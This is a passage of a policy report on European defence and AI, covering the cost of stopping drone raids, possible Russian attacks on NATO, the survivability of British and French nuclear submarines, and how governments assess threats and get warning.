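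| How 300 drones are stopped | Cost to the defender | Cost of the raid |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Patriot missiles | $1.2 billion | $10.5 million |
| 600 interceptor drones | $1.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 540 interceptor drones and 30 Patriot missiles | $121 million | $10.5 million |

The defender spends 114 times as much as the attacker if it uses only missiles, and a seventh as much if it uses only interceptor drones. In the mixed case, nearly all the money goes on stopping the tenth of the raid that interceptor drones can't catch. Jet-powered drones matter so much because they may be too fast for interceptor drones. UA.NEWS's *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian crews told the BBC some Shaheds had already outpaced their interceptors.

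In practice, defenders also use guns, jamming and cheaper missiles, and they save Patriots for ballistic missiles. Firing a $4 million interceptor can still make sense to protect a power station, but supply is limited. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, delivered 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in 2025, so firing one at each target in a raid of 300 would use up nearly half of that year's output. Ukraine already has a severe shortage of them.

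### Production and repair

AI can help design parts, schedule factory work and predict vehicle breakdowns. It can also speed up the software updates that counter new enemy tactics. But AI doesn't supply explosives, machine tools or metals. China refines nearly all the world's gallium and heavy rare earths, which are used in sensors and motors. Europe is probably more than a decade away from mining its own rare earths.

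Even so, Europe now makes six times as many 155 mm artillery shells as it did in 2022, and the German company Diehl makes ten times as many interceptors for its IRIS-T air defence system as it did in 2021.

### A Russian attack with less American help

According to Everts and Scazzieri, several member states' intelligence services think that Russia could pose a significant military challenge to NATO allies as early as 2027. In the same volume, Ondrej Ditrych describes three possible attacks, all of which assume that the fighting in Ukraine has stopped. Russia might test NATO's response with a small operation in Estonia or on Svalbard, or launch an all-out war from the Arctic to eastern Poland. Ditrych considers the most likely of the three to be a limited invasion of Estonia or the Suwałki corridor, the strip of Poland and Lithuania between Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

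A limited invasion would begin with disinformation, followed by a short wave of drone and missile strikes and then a ground offensive. Russia would make nuclear threats to try to keep other countries out. Better AI would help Russia most in the first days, when Russia could use it to hide preparations, choose targets and coordinate strikes so that cheap drones exhausted the defences before missiles arrived. It would help less with holding ground among the region's forests and lakes, which would require infantry. NATO would have to bring reinforcements quickly, and Europe still needs to invest about €70 billion in the roads, bridges and railways that would carry them.

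The United States had about 85,000 troops in Europe before its latest reductions, but European states would find it harder to replace the other military support it provides. Giuseppe Spatafora, another contributor to the volume, writes that NATO's plans depend on capabilities that come almost exclusively from the United States. These include surveillance from space, electronic warfare, command systems and the means to destroy enemy air defences. The F-35 fighters that many European air forces fly also need software and mission data that the United States largely controls. NATO still plans for the Americans to supply a third of its capabilities by 2032, but a leaked Pentagon memo from 2025 described substantial American support against a Russian advance as unlikely.

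In early March 2025, days after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and blocked its access to commercial satellite pictures that the US government had bought. Ukraine relied on American intelligence for warnings of missile launches and for finding distant targets. The United States resumed sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted a US proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

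During that week Russian troops retook most of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. They were already gaining ground there, so it is hard to know how much the pause contributed. The pause is better evidence of coercion than the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, because Washington wanted a concession and restored the service when it got one. But Ukraine was not a treaty ally, and the United States would have more to lose by doing the same to Poland. Ukraine now faces limits on Starlink, the American satellite internet service, over occupied territory. Zelensky said in November that he did not know who had made the political decision.

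### If Russia received better AI from China

China's material support for Russia includes components that help Russia rebuild its forces. MP-IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* cites reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models in hospitals and training. In October 2025, a Ukrainian intelligence official accused China of supplying satellite data for Russian strikes, and the Kremlin replied that Russia had its own satellites. There is no good public evidence that China has given Russia advanced targeting software or an unreleased model, so the rest of this variant is conjecture.

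Suppose Chinese software helped Russian drones avoid defences, and the share Ukraine or a European state could stop fell from 83 per cent to 70. In a raid of 300 drones, the number getting through would rise from 51 to 90. A fairly small improvement in the attacker's AI could therefore nearly double the damage, even without a decisive advantage. Chinese satellite intelligence might help Russia even more, because it would improve every later step of an attack.

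China would have reasons to hold back, since European governments might respond with sanctions and Ukrainian forces could capture the equipment and pass it to the Americans. Russia would also have to connect the software to its own radars, drones and headquarters. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this kind of integration as the key to China's own military AI goals. Ditrych thinks Russia adapts its tactics well but has trouble turning those adaptations into deeper reform. European exercises should include this variant, but basing the whole defence budget on it would be a mistake.

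### What Europe's measures would deliver, and when

If Russia could be ready in 2027, a measure that delivers in 2030 leaves a gap of about three years.

| Measure | What it would add | When |
|---|---|---|
| Maven in NATO | Faster analysis and targeting | Since 2025 |
| European Drone Defence Initiative | Shared detection, jamming and interceptors | First capacity planned for the end of 2026, completion for the end of 2027 |
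| SAFE loans | Up to €150 billion for weapons | Payments until the end of 2030 |
| IRIS², an EU satellite network | Secure communications | About 2030 |
| European Long-Range Strike Approach | New long-range missiles | End of the decade |

**Drone defence** offers the most protection soonest. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO sent fighters, including Dutch F-35s, to shoot some of them down. The EU announced its drone initiative the following month. Interceptor drones are cheap and quick to build, and companies in several European countries now make drones with Ukrainian partners. The timetable is plausible if governments buy what already works in Ukraine, but much less so if each insists on its own design. Tactics in Ukraine change within months, so a system finished in 2027 will need constant updating.

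**SAFE** lends EU states money for defence purchases, mostly joint ones, and at least 65 per cent of the value of the components must come from the EU, Ukraine or associated countries such as Norway. The loans help governments that face high borrowing costs. But they don't make missile factories deliver sooner, and several countries will wait years for air defence systems they have ordered. American deliveries to Finland, Estonia and Switzerland are also late.

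**Shared intelligence** depends on trust as well as satellites. In January 2026, President Macron claimed that France supplied two thirds of the intelligence Ukraine received. That would be a large change in a year, but outsiders can't verify it. Germany plans to spend €35 billion on military space, but the results will arrive gradually. Until then, European governments could share more of what they already collect and buy more satellite images from European companies.

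NATO bought its version of Maven in March 2025, two weeks after the United States resumed sharing intelligence with Ukraine. The system is available now, which is a strong argument for it. Freethink says it went from detection to a firing decision in about 12 seconds in NATO trials, but gives no source. The disadvantage is that Palantir, an American company, maintains it under American law. At least ten EU states also have contracts with Palantir. NATO should test whether its headquarters could keep working if the updates, or the system itself, stopped.

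**European suppliers** could eventually replace much of this. Helsing makes military AI and drones, and older firms such as Rheinmetall and MBDA are starting to do the same. Incompatible standards seem to be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of talent. In the EU Institute's volume, Clotilde Bômont finds that member states are building separate military clouds and data systems that often can't exchange information. France favours its own companies, while Poland depends on American technology. Even with a good model, an AI system that can't receive a neighbour's radar data will perform worse than its designers promised.

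### Faster weapons and accidental escalation

Some critics think Europe would make itself less safe by matching a rival's speed. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, warns that AI could speed up combat until people can't keep up with it and wars spiral out of human control. Suppose a Russian drone strays into Estonia because jamming has confused its navigation. An automatic system shoots it down, Russian software classifies the launch as an attack and fires at the launcher, and the Estonian side fires back. Each response follows its rules, but several exchanges could take place before a minister hears of the first. Foreign Policy (2026) adds that general-purpose models fail in unfamiliar ways and can be manipulated, so a third party could try to provoke such an exchange.

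Refusing to automate is also dangerous. People can't aim by hand at hundreds of drones arriving at once, and a state that expects its defences to fail may feel pressure to strike first. Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to deliberate, provided they don't use the time saved to fire sooner.

The risk depends heavily on what the machine is allowed to attack. Shooting down a drone over one's own territory usually kills nobody, and a mistake usually does little harm as long as the system can reliably recognise airliners. An automatic strike on a launcher inside Russia is far more dangerous, especially near the nuclear bases on the Kola Peninsula, where Russian leaders might think their nuclear deterrent was under attack. European states could let machines fire at drones in their own airspace but require a human decision for any strike across the border. This would slow their strikes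 on launchers somewhat but would hardly affect the drone defences they need most urgently.

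## Whether British and French nuclear deterrence would hold

British and French nuclear weapons could deter a rival with much better AI, because a single missile submarine can destroy several cities. But the weapons deter only if enough would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. Strategists call weapons that could do this a second-strike force. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a rival could gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state only if it reduced the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept.

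Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that a state with a secure second-strike force can resist a far stronger one. They said contests between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on which side cares more about the outcome and will run the greater risk. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they can't make North Korea give up anything it values highly.

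### One or two submarines at sea

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, gives these estimates for the British and French nuclear forces.

| January 2026 | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the stockpile | 225 | 290 |
| Missile submarines | 4 | 4 |
| Warheads on one submarine | About 40 | Up to 96 |
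| Nuclear-capable aircraft | None (12 planned, for American bombs) | About 50 |
| Submarine missiles | From a pool shared with the US Navy | French |

Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine on patrol and usually have another in overhaul. An attacker knows where the boats in port are and could destroy them with a few missiles, and Russia has about 4,400 warheads. After a surprise attack, Britain might therefore have one submarine left, and France one submarine and any aircraft that had escaped.

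Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each submarine at sea, and finding one doesn't help it find the others. Its chance of finding them all is 50 per cent if there is one submarine, 25 per cent if there are two and 0.4 per cent if there are eight. Most work on AI and nuclear deterrence is about the United States, Russia and China, so its reassuring conclusions apply less well to Britain and France.

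The British force also has little spare capacity. Its patrols now reportedly last 150 to 200 days, compared with 60 to 70 in the 1970s, because repairs have taken too long and the replacement submarines are late. Longer patrols give a rival fewer departures to watch, but Kristensen and Korda think the longer patrols may have contributed to accidents and operating errors. Britain's last successful Trident missile test was more than a decade ago. If the United States ended its support, the missiles already on board would still work, but Britain would eventually have trouble maintaining them.

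### Finding the submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and noise from ships and the sea can mask it. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in February 2009.

An attacker also has to keep track of a submarine after finding it. A submarine moving at 5 knots and last heard 24 hours ago could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of England and Wales. The attacker would then have to sink it before it could fire.

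AI could help find submarines by combining weak evidence from many sensors. Sonar might pick up a faint sound, a magnetic sensor might detect the steel hull, and satellite radar might show a slight wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow up on the most promising signals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect advanced AI to create opportunities for a disarming strike. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts their view with that of RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI may help the hiding side more than the searching side by improving deception.

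Winter-Levy and Lalwani also think the submarines will probably stay hidden. Most underwater drones can't stay out for long or communicate secretly over long distances. A navy protecting its submarines could also sabotage an enemy's sensors in contested waters, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. They cite the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. In one past exception, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Those submarines were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

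The Americans never came close to being able to destroy every Soviet weapon, but an attacker would need to find far fewer British or French ones. Each country also sends out all its missile submarines from a single base, Faslane in Scotland and Île Longue in Brittany, so a rival knows where every patrol begins and could station drones nearby to try to follow the submarines. But the British and French navies can guard these waters closely, and the open Atlantic is much harder to search than the routes the Soviet submarines used. The submarines can also hide across a huge area because French missiles have a range of more than 9,000 kilometres and British ones more than 10,000. Continuous tracking seems unlikely with known methods, but it is a more realistic danger for one submarine than for a whole fleet.

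Even a false belief that AI could find submarines would be dangerous. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends as much on what opponents believe it can do as on what it can do. A British prime minister who wrongly thought that Britain's only nuclear-armed submarine at sea had been found might feel pressure to fire its missiles before losing them.

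### Intercepting the warheads

A rival could also try to stop the warheads in flight. It would have to detect the launch, predict where each warhead was going and hit it while it travelled at about 20 times the speed of sound, all in less than half an hour. Decoys make this harder, because in space a light object can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. AI could learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need data on British and French decoys. Both governments keep that data secret and could falsify it during tests.

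The United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system. Winter-Levy says the system might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. This is less reassuring for Britain than for Russia, because a British submarine carries about 40 warheads and North Korea has only about 60 in total. But British missiles are more advanced and can come from many directions.

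Moscow's missile defence system has 68 interceptors, according to independent estimates. If each one hit a warhead, at least 28 of the 96 on a fully loaded French submarine would still get through. The system could in theory stop all 40 warheads from a British submarine, but some interceptors would miss and others would hit decoys. Russia would need years to build a much larger system and could not easily hide it, so Britain and France would have some time to respond. France has already ordered another version of its submarine missile, and each new version is supposed to be harder to intercept.

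### Why the average number of warheads misleads

Suppose France has one submarine at sea with 96 warheads. The attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding and sinking the submarine before it fires, and the attacker's defences stop 90 per cent of any warheads fired. On average, 96 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.8 warheads arrive. If the defences stop 99 per cent, the average falls to 0.48.

An average of less than half a warhead makes it seem that deterrence has failed, but it hides two very different outcomes. If the attacker sinks the submarine, nothing arrives. If the submarine survives, it fires all 96 warheads, and the chance that at least one gets through defences that stop 99 per cent is

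1 − 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 62 per cent.

The submarine has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving, so the overall chance that at least one warhead hits the attacker is 31 per cent. The chance of two or more hits is about one in eight.

The table gives the same calculation for a British submarine with 40 warheads, and for both submarines at sea together.

| At sea | Share of warheads stopped | Average number arriving | Chance that at least one arrives |
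|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine | 90% | 2.0 | 49% |
| British submarine | 99% | 0.2 | 17% |
| French submarine | 90% | 4.8 | 50% |
| French submarine | 99% | 0.48 | 31% |
| Both | 90% | 6.8 | 75% |
| Both | 99% | 0.68 | 42% |

These figures assume that the defences have a separate, equal chance of stopping each warhead. If they instead had a 99 per cent chance of stopping all the warheads and a 1 per cent chance of stopping none, a surviving French submarine would still get an average of 0.96 warheads through, but the chance that any arrive would fall from 62 per cent to 1 per cent. The real chance is probably between these two, because a decoy that fools the defences once will probably fool them again. The last two rows also assume that finding one submarine doesn't help the attacker find the other, though a new detection method might well work on both.

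These probabilities are not forecasts, and the attacker would not know the true ones either, because it could not rehearse an attack on every submarine without starting the war.

Experts disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons achieves little if the rest can still devastate the attacker's cities. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. This idea is worrying for Britain and France, because a rival with better AI would have to destroy fewer weapons before the damage from retaliation looked tolerable. French strategists have traditionally argued that retaliation only has to do more damage than France is worth to the attacker. That argument is convincing if the attacker wants territory, but less so if its leaders think their own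 survival depends on winning.

### Disrupting the order to fire

Without attacking the submarines, a rival could try to stop the order to fire from reaching them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. GPT-6 Astra's success in Zero Energy, a simulated network, makes the danger more credible, but a nuclear command system would be much harder to attack. Nuclear states use several separate systems, some of which may not be digital. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the target might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

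Britain also has a way to order retaliation that doesn't depend on communications. Each of its nuclear-armed submarines carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation, so an attacker could not rely on preventing a counterstrike by killing the government.

The letters would help much less in a limited war. If a rival blocked communications for two days during an invasion of Estonia, Britain would still exist, so the submarine's commander would have no reason to open the letter. The delay could also give the rival more time to search for the submarine.

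### A sudden breakthrough

The strongest argument that deterrence could fail is that a successful first strike could begin and end a war within hours. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could undermine the balance that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion. Other states could see a rival laying sensors across the ocean or building thousands of interceptors, but they might not notice if it found a much better way to analyse data it already had. Britain could not respond quickly to such a breakthrough with new submarines, since it began building its next class in 2016 and expects the first to enter service in the early 2030s.

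The rival's leaders would still risk losing their cities if they relied on a system that had never been tested in war. That is a strong reason for caution, but whether they act cautiously depends on their judgement. Britain and France can at least reduce the danger by changing submarine patrol routes and improving decoys without waiting for evidence of a breakthrough.

### What nuclear weapons can't deter

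Nuclear threats are credible only when a state's survival or other vital interests are at stake. Access denial, economic pressure and covert interference usually do too little damage to meet that threshold. France, for example, could not credibly threaten to launch nuclear missiles if an American company suspended an AI model. Britain's nuclear weapons did not deter Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982 or Russian agents from using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

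A rival with better AI could put more pressure on European governments without crossing the nuclear threshold. It could raise the price of its models, gradually restrict access to them and carry out cyberattacks that were hard to trace. Each step might be too small to justify even a conventional military response, but together they could leave a government with very little freedom to act.

Nuclear weapons limit how far a rival can coerce a state through sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations. These have rarely forced nuclear-armed states to give up what they value most. British and French arsenals therefore protect the two countries against demands for territory or a change of government, but help much less in disputes over trade or technology.

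### Protecting states without nuclear weapons

Most European states depend on the United States for nuclear protection. It probably keeps about 100 to 120 nuclear bombs in Europe. Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian aircraft could carry some of them in wartime, but the bombs remain in American custody. In March 2025, President Trump cast doubt on whether he would defend allies that did not spend enough on their own defence.

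Even with a more committed president, allies would have to ask whether the United States would risk New York to save Vilnius. AI could make the American promise to defend them more believable by improving US missile defences, which would lower the risk to New York. A Russian or Chinese lead in AI could make the promise less believable.

Britain and France are trying to add to the American guarantee. In the Northwood Declaration of 10 July 2025, they agreed that their nuclear forces would stay independent but could be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. A joint steering group first met in December, when British officials observed a French nuclear air exercise. According to Kristensen and Korda, the two countries could also coordinate submarine patrols. This might be the most useful form of coordination, because it could keep both countries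 from being at their weakest at the same time.

On 2 March 2026, President Macron announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing the size of its stockpile. The increase will be the first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*. He also introduced "forward deterrence", which gives selected allies a larger part in French nuclear exercises and lets France temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to their territory. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists these allies as Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden. Spreading the aircraft across more airfields would also make it harder for an attacker to destroy all of the aircraft.

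France alone will still decide whether to use its nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes the offer as partly an attempt to stop other countries from building their own, while Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée* regards it as a realistic addition to NATO's nuclear deterrence. The idea that French vital interests extend beyond France goes back to a 1972 defence white paper, according to *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026), which notes that attempts to discuss it with European partners after the Cold War often achieved little.

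Allies have good reasons to doubt that the French promise could replace the American one. A French president might be no more willing than an American one to risk a city for Tallinn, and Estonia was not on the March list. France is closer to the danger and would suffer more from a Russian victory, but its nuclear force is much smaller. Macron's term ends in May 2027, and his successor could abandon the policy. The disarmament campaign ICAN France (2026) has circulated criticism that he made such a large change without a parliamentary debate. The lack of a debate may make the policy easier to reverse.

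France also reserves the right to fire one nuclear weapon as a final warning. According to *More warheads, less transparency* (Barone, 2026), Macron said France would not repeat this strike. A warning strike gives France an option between doing nothing and destroying cities, which might make its promise to an ally more believable. But Russia could respond with its own nuclear strike.

### Ways to strengthen the forces, and what they cost

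**More submarines at sea** would help most, but they are expensive. Britain has budgeted £31 billion for its four new submarines, with another £10 billion in reserve. A fifth submarine would cost less than a quarter of that total because the design already exists, but it would still cost billions and need another crew. Either country can send out extra submarines in a crisis, as France reportedly did in March 2022, when it had three at sea. That leaves fewer ready for the following months, and the rival may see the extra departures as preparation for an attack.

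**Decoys** cost less than submarines but can still be expensive. In the 1970s Britain developed Chevaline, a system that used decoys to get its missiles past Moscow's defences. It cost about £1 billion and took up so much room that each missile could carry only two warheads instead of three. Decoys that imitate the sound of a submarine would cost much less and could be ready sooner.

**Different delivery systems** protect a country against a breakthrough that affects only one of them. France plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft by 2035, which would roughly double the present number. Britain has had no air-launched nuclear weapons of its own since 1998. Its planned F-35As will carry American bombs, so they won't help if the United States refuses to release those weapons. Aircraft are easier to destroy than submarines, and an enemy can't tell whether an approaching Rafale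 carries a nuclear or a conventional weapon.

**Better-protected command systems** are probably the best value. Britain and France could use the latest AI models to look for weaknesses in their own networks, and keep means of communication that don't depend on software. Letting lower-ranking officers order a launch would also make it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation, but Winter-Levy warns that such changes raise the risk of an accident. Adding warheads carries political risks too. Russia may respond by building more, and no treaty has limited the American and Russian long-range arsenals since February 2026.

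**Human control of launch** matters because AI could mislead a government as well as help an attacker. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, warns that AI can speed up nuclear decisions while biasing them and making the reasons for them harder to understand. Kristensen and Korda think nuclear states now use AI mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests using AI to explore millions of scenarios while people still make the decisions. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

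Britain and France give up little by making this promise. A hidden submarine can wait hours or days before firing, so its government has time to check whether a warning is real. A country with missiles in fixed silos may have only minutes to fire them before an incoming attack destroys them.

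## How governments assess the threat and what warning they would get

To assess a threat, a government judges what another state could do to it (capability), whether that state wants to (intent), how exposed its own country is (vulnerability), and how much time it would have to prepare (warning time). France could invade Belgium, but Belgium doesn't plan for it because France has no such intent.

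In February 2025, for example, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service estimated that once the war in Ukraine stopped or froze, Russia could fight a local war against one neighbour within six months, threaten the Baltic region within two years, and wage a large-scale war in Europe within five if the United States stayed out, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia may find opportunity to launch large-scale war on Europe*. The service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025*, published that December, kept this estimate and gave three main conditions for an attack. The war in Ukraine has to end or freeze, which would free Russian troops. Russia has to see NATO as weak or divided, especially if it thinks the United States won't help. And Russian forces have to keep growing while Western forces fail to keep pace.

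Lithuania's intelligence services were less alarmed and thought Russia would need three to five years to prepare even limited action against NATO, according to LRT's *Lithuania’s intelligence plays up Russia threat in annual report* (2025). The two countries are allies and presumably share much of their evidence, so the gap between their estimates gives some idea of how uncertain such estimates are. The 2026 Munich Security Report nevertheless used the shorter estimates of six months and two years, according to TVP World (2026).

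Analysts can make estimates like these because outsiders can count soldiers and shells, and because a ceasefire gives them a date to measure from. That date could be unclear if the ceasefire were repeatedly violated, because analysts would have to decide whether the war had stopped. About half of the 269 people surveyed by the French military research institute IRSEM expected Ukraine to have such a ceasefire in 2030, according to a summary by the Brussels defence scholar Daniel Fiott (2026).

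### Why AI makes assessment harder

AI capability changes too quickly for the time scales that threat assessments usually use. The Danish service calls anything up to two years "short term" and two to five years "medium term". An AI capability that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold in five years. That figure is only illustrative, but a "medium term" forecast means very little when AI changes this quickly. Denmark publishes its outlook only once a year, and about five years passed between the EU's last two threat assessments.

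Developers may also never release their best systems. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 without selling it to the public, but it could have kept the model secret. Analysts who test only what is on the market would then underestimate the leader. The Danish service has the same difficulty with quantum computers. It thinks that within 10 to 15 years China could build one that breaks current encryption, but warns that developers don't always publish their progress. It also expects worldwide uncertainty about digital communications as soon as people believe such a machine exists. A rumour about a secret AI model could have a similar effect.

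A state's intent can change with an election. The Danish outlook of December 2025 was the first to present the United States as a possible challenge to Danish security, although American capabilities had hardly changed since the previous outlook. In ArcticToday's *Danish intelligence recasts U.S. as security challenge in seismic shift*, the Danish defence scholar Jon Rahbek-Clemmensen called this "almost a seismic shift".

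A country's assessment of a threat can also change when its government does. Fiott discusses a study by researchers at Ghent University, which found that Slovakia's official view of Russia shifted when Robert Fico returned to power, although Slovakia's distance from Russia had not changed.

### What official assessments contain

In the Council of the EU's *Common Understanding* (9 July 2026), the EU's governments jointly describe Russia as the most immediate and direct threat, and China as a "critical long-term strategic challenge" whose support is crucial to Russia's war. They call the United States "our most important strategic partner", but say it is "recalibrating" its priorities and reviewing its contribution to Europe's defence.

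The paper takes AI seriously but says little about it. It expects states that lead in AI to gain "structural advantages" by combining decision-making, military systems, information manipulation and economic power, which would concentrate power in fewer hands. This is close to the concern about decisive strategic advantage. The paper warns in general terms about dependence and the use of supply chains as weapons, but it does not discuss the possibility that Europe could lose access to AI models. The entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Common Understanding* (2026) lists versions from 1 and 21 June, so diplomats were still drafting the paper when Washington issued its directive of 12 June. They had four weeks to mention the directive but did not do so.

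Fiott criticises the paper for a different omission, its failure to mention Greenland when discussing tension in the Arctic, which he thinks damages its credibility. He also finds it much franker about China than about the United States, and objects that it mixes policy advice with analysis. The European Parliament had been blunter earlier in the year, describing American threats to Greenland's sovereignty as a major threat to the EU's strategic interests, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU must respond decisively to any form of coercion* (2026).

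A paper that has to suit 27 governments will probably always avoid some subjects. The Ghent researchers sort European countries into five groups by how they see Russia. Estonia, Poland and five others fear for their territory. Germany, France, Britain and four more regard Russia as their main security threat. Belgium, Austria and Bulgaria consider the threat important but not dominant, while Spain, Italy and eight others see a threat to the European order more than to themselves. Slovakia, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán, did not treat Russia as a threat. The largest European war since 1945 did not remove these differences, so a lead in AI that nobody can see is unlikely to unite these governments.

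National services can be more direct. The Danish service writes that the United States uses economic and technological power even against allies, and that military force against them is no longer out of the question. The Dutch civilian service AIVD (2026) concluded from American operations in Venezuela and Iran that Washington will intervene where it thinks other countries threaten its position or important interests. The Norwegian Intelligence Service's *Focus 2026* (2026) opens with a chapter on the return of spheres of influence. The service's director, Nils Andreas Stensønes, wrote of politics in which "might makes right", according to High North News (2026).

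The Danish outlook covers AI only briefly, mostly as a field of competition between the United States and China and for uses such as drone warfare. Denmark finished it before Mythos Preview and the June directive, so the gap is easier to excuse than the EU's. The Dutch services did more, publishing a joint analysis of AI's effect on national security in December 2024. The government cites that analysis in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Secret versions of all these assessments may cover more than the public ones.

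### An example for a state without nuclear weapons

A hypothetical country of ten million people near the Baltic Sea belongs to the EU and NATO. It does not border Russia, has no frontier AI laboratory, and runs most of its public services on American software. Its government wants to compare four threats from each of the three rivals over the next two years.

The figures below are illustrative guesses. A harm of 1 means a disruption that public services can absorb, 10 means weeks of national disruption or a major political concession, 100 means a long national emergency, and 1,000 means war on the country's territory. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by its harm.

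| Threat | Rival | Chance in two years | Harm | Expected harm | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | Russia | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Six months to two years after a ceasefire |
| Political coercion | United States | 50% | 10 | 5 | Days to weeks |
| Cyberattack | Russia | 40% | 10 | 4 | Usually none |
| Political coercion | China | 30% | 10 | 3 | Weeks |
| Political coercion | Russia | 20% | 10 | 2 | Weeks |
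| Cyberattack | China | 15% | 10 | 1.5 | Usually none |
| Access denial | China | 10% | 10 | 1 | Weeks |
| Access denial | United States | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | Hours |
| Conventional attack | United States | 0.05% | 1,000 | 0.5 | Weeks |
| Conventional attack | China | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | Months |
| Cyberattack | United States | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | Usually none |
| Access denial | Russia | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | Days |

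"Cyberattack" here means an attack that stops an essential service. Chinese hackers are already inside some European networks. Norway's police security service reported that the group Salt Typhoon had exploited vulnerable network devices in Norway, according to The Record (2026). But that campaign was espionage, so the table lists a lower probability of such an attack for China than for Russia. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service thinks it highly likely (above 90 per cent on its scale) that Russia will develop new ways of putting pressure on Denmark.

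The ranking depends most on the chance of a Russian attack. If that chance is 0.4 per cent instead of 2, the attack's expected harm falls from 20 to 4, and American coercion moves to the top. Danish analysts would describe both chances as "highly unlikely", a label for anything below 10 per cent. For a threat this destructive, chances in that range give an expected harm anywhere from almost 0 to nearly 100. Intelligence services are right to avoid false precision, but a government can't set priorities with a category that wide.

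**American access denial** ranks low because its score in the table is based on another short interruption to the newest models, as in June 2026. A complete loss of American cloud services might score 100. At a chance of 1 per cent it would add only 1 to the total, but at 5 per cent it would equal the score for American coercion. Anyone who ranks access denial near the top must believe that a complete cutoff is realistic or that their country would cope with it very badly.

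The United States would probably do the most harm by staying out of a war. If it publicly doubted its promise to defend Europe, and the chance of a Russian attack tripled to 6 per cent, expected harm would rise by 40, several times the total of all the American rows. If better AI helped only Russia's hackers, and raised the chance of a serious Russian cyberattack from 40 to 60 per cent, expected harm would rise by only 2.

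The ranking also depends on where a country is. Portugal might put the chance of a Russian attack at 0.1 per cent and reasonably worry more about coercion. Estonia would put the chance of a Russian attack higher than the hypothetical country does. Denmark would need a higher figure for American military action because of Greenland.

How well a warning prepares a country depends on how long the response takes, so a long warning can leave it worse prepared than a short one. If Russia could fight a regional war two years after a ceasefire and new air defences take three years to arrive, the government has to order them a year before the ceasefire. Losing access to an AI model comes with only hours of warning, but a hospital with a tested reserve can recover in a day or so.

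### Who would give the warning

The funding figures in the table are mostly from 2025, when Negele and colleagues compared these bodies. The information on model access is as of late 2026 where a more recent account exists.

| Body | Mandate | Money and staff | Access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and research, including national security | £100 million at first, another £240 million pledged in 2025; more than 100 technical staff | Wide, but reportedly not Mythos 5.1 |
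| EU AI Office | Regulating developers; nothing on defence or national security | €46 million at first; slow hiring | Can demand information, but most duties begin when a model enters the EU market |
| INESIA (France) | Evaluation and security, including national security | Shares the staff of existing institutes; critics say its funding is less stable than Britain's | Exchanges information through an international network of AI safety institutes |
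| German bodies | No central institute; units in the chancellery, several ministries and the cyber agency BSI | No single budget or staff | BSI could not test Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Intelligence services | Other states' secrets and plans | Mostly secret | Depends on sources and allies |

Britain is well ahead. Its institute can ignore many civil service rules on hiring and pay, and it recruited leading researchers within three months of opening. A "strategic awareness" team tracks warning signs and briefs senior officials. Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 people work on AI policy and awareness across the institute and its parent ministry.

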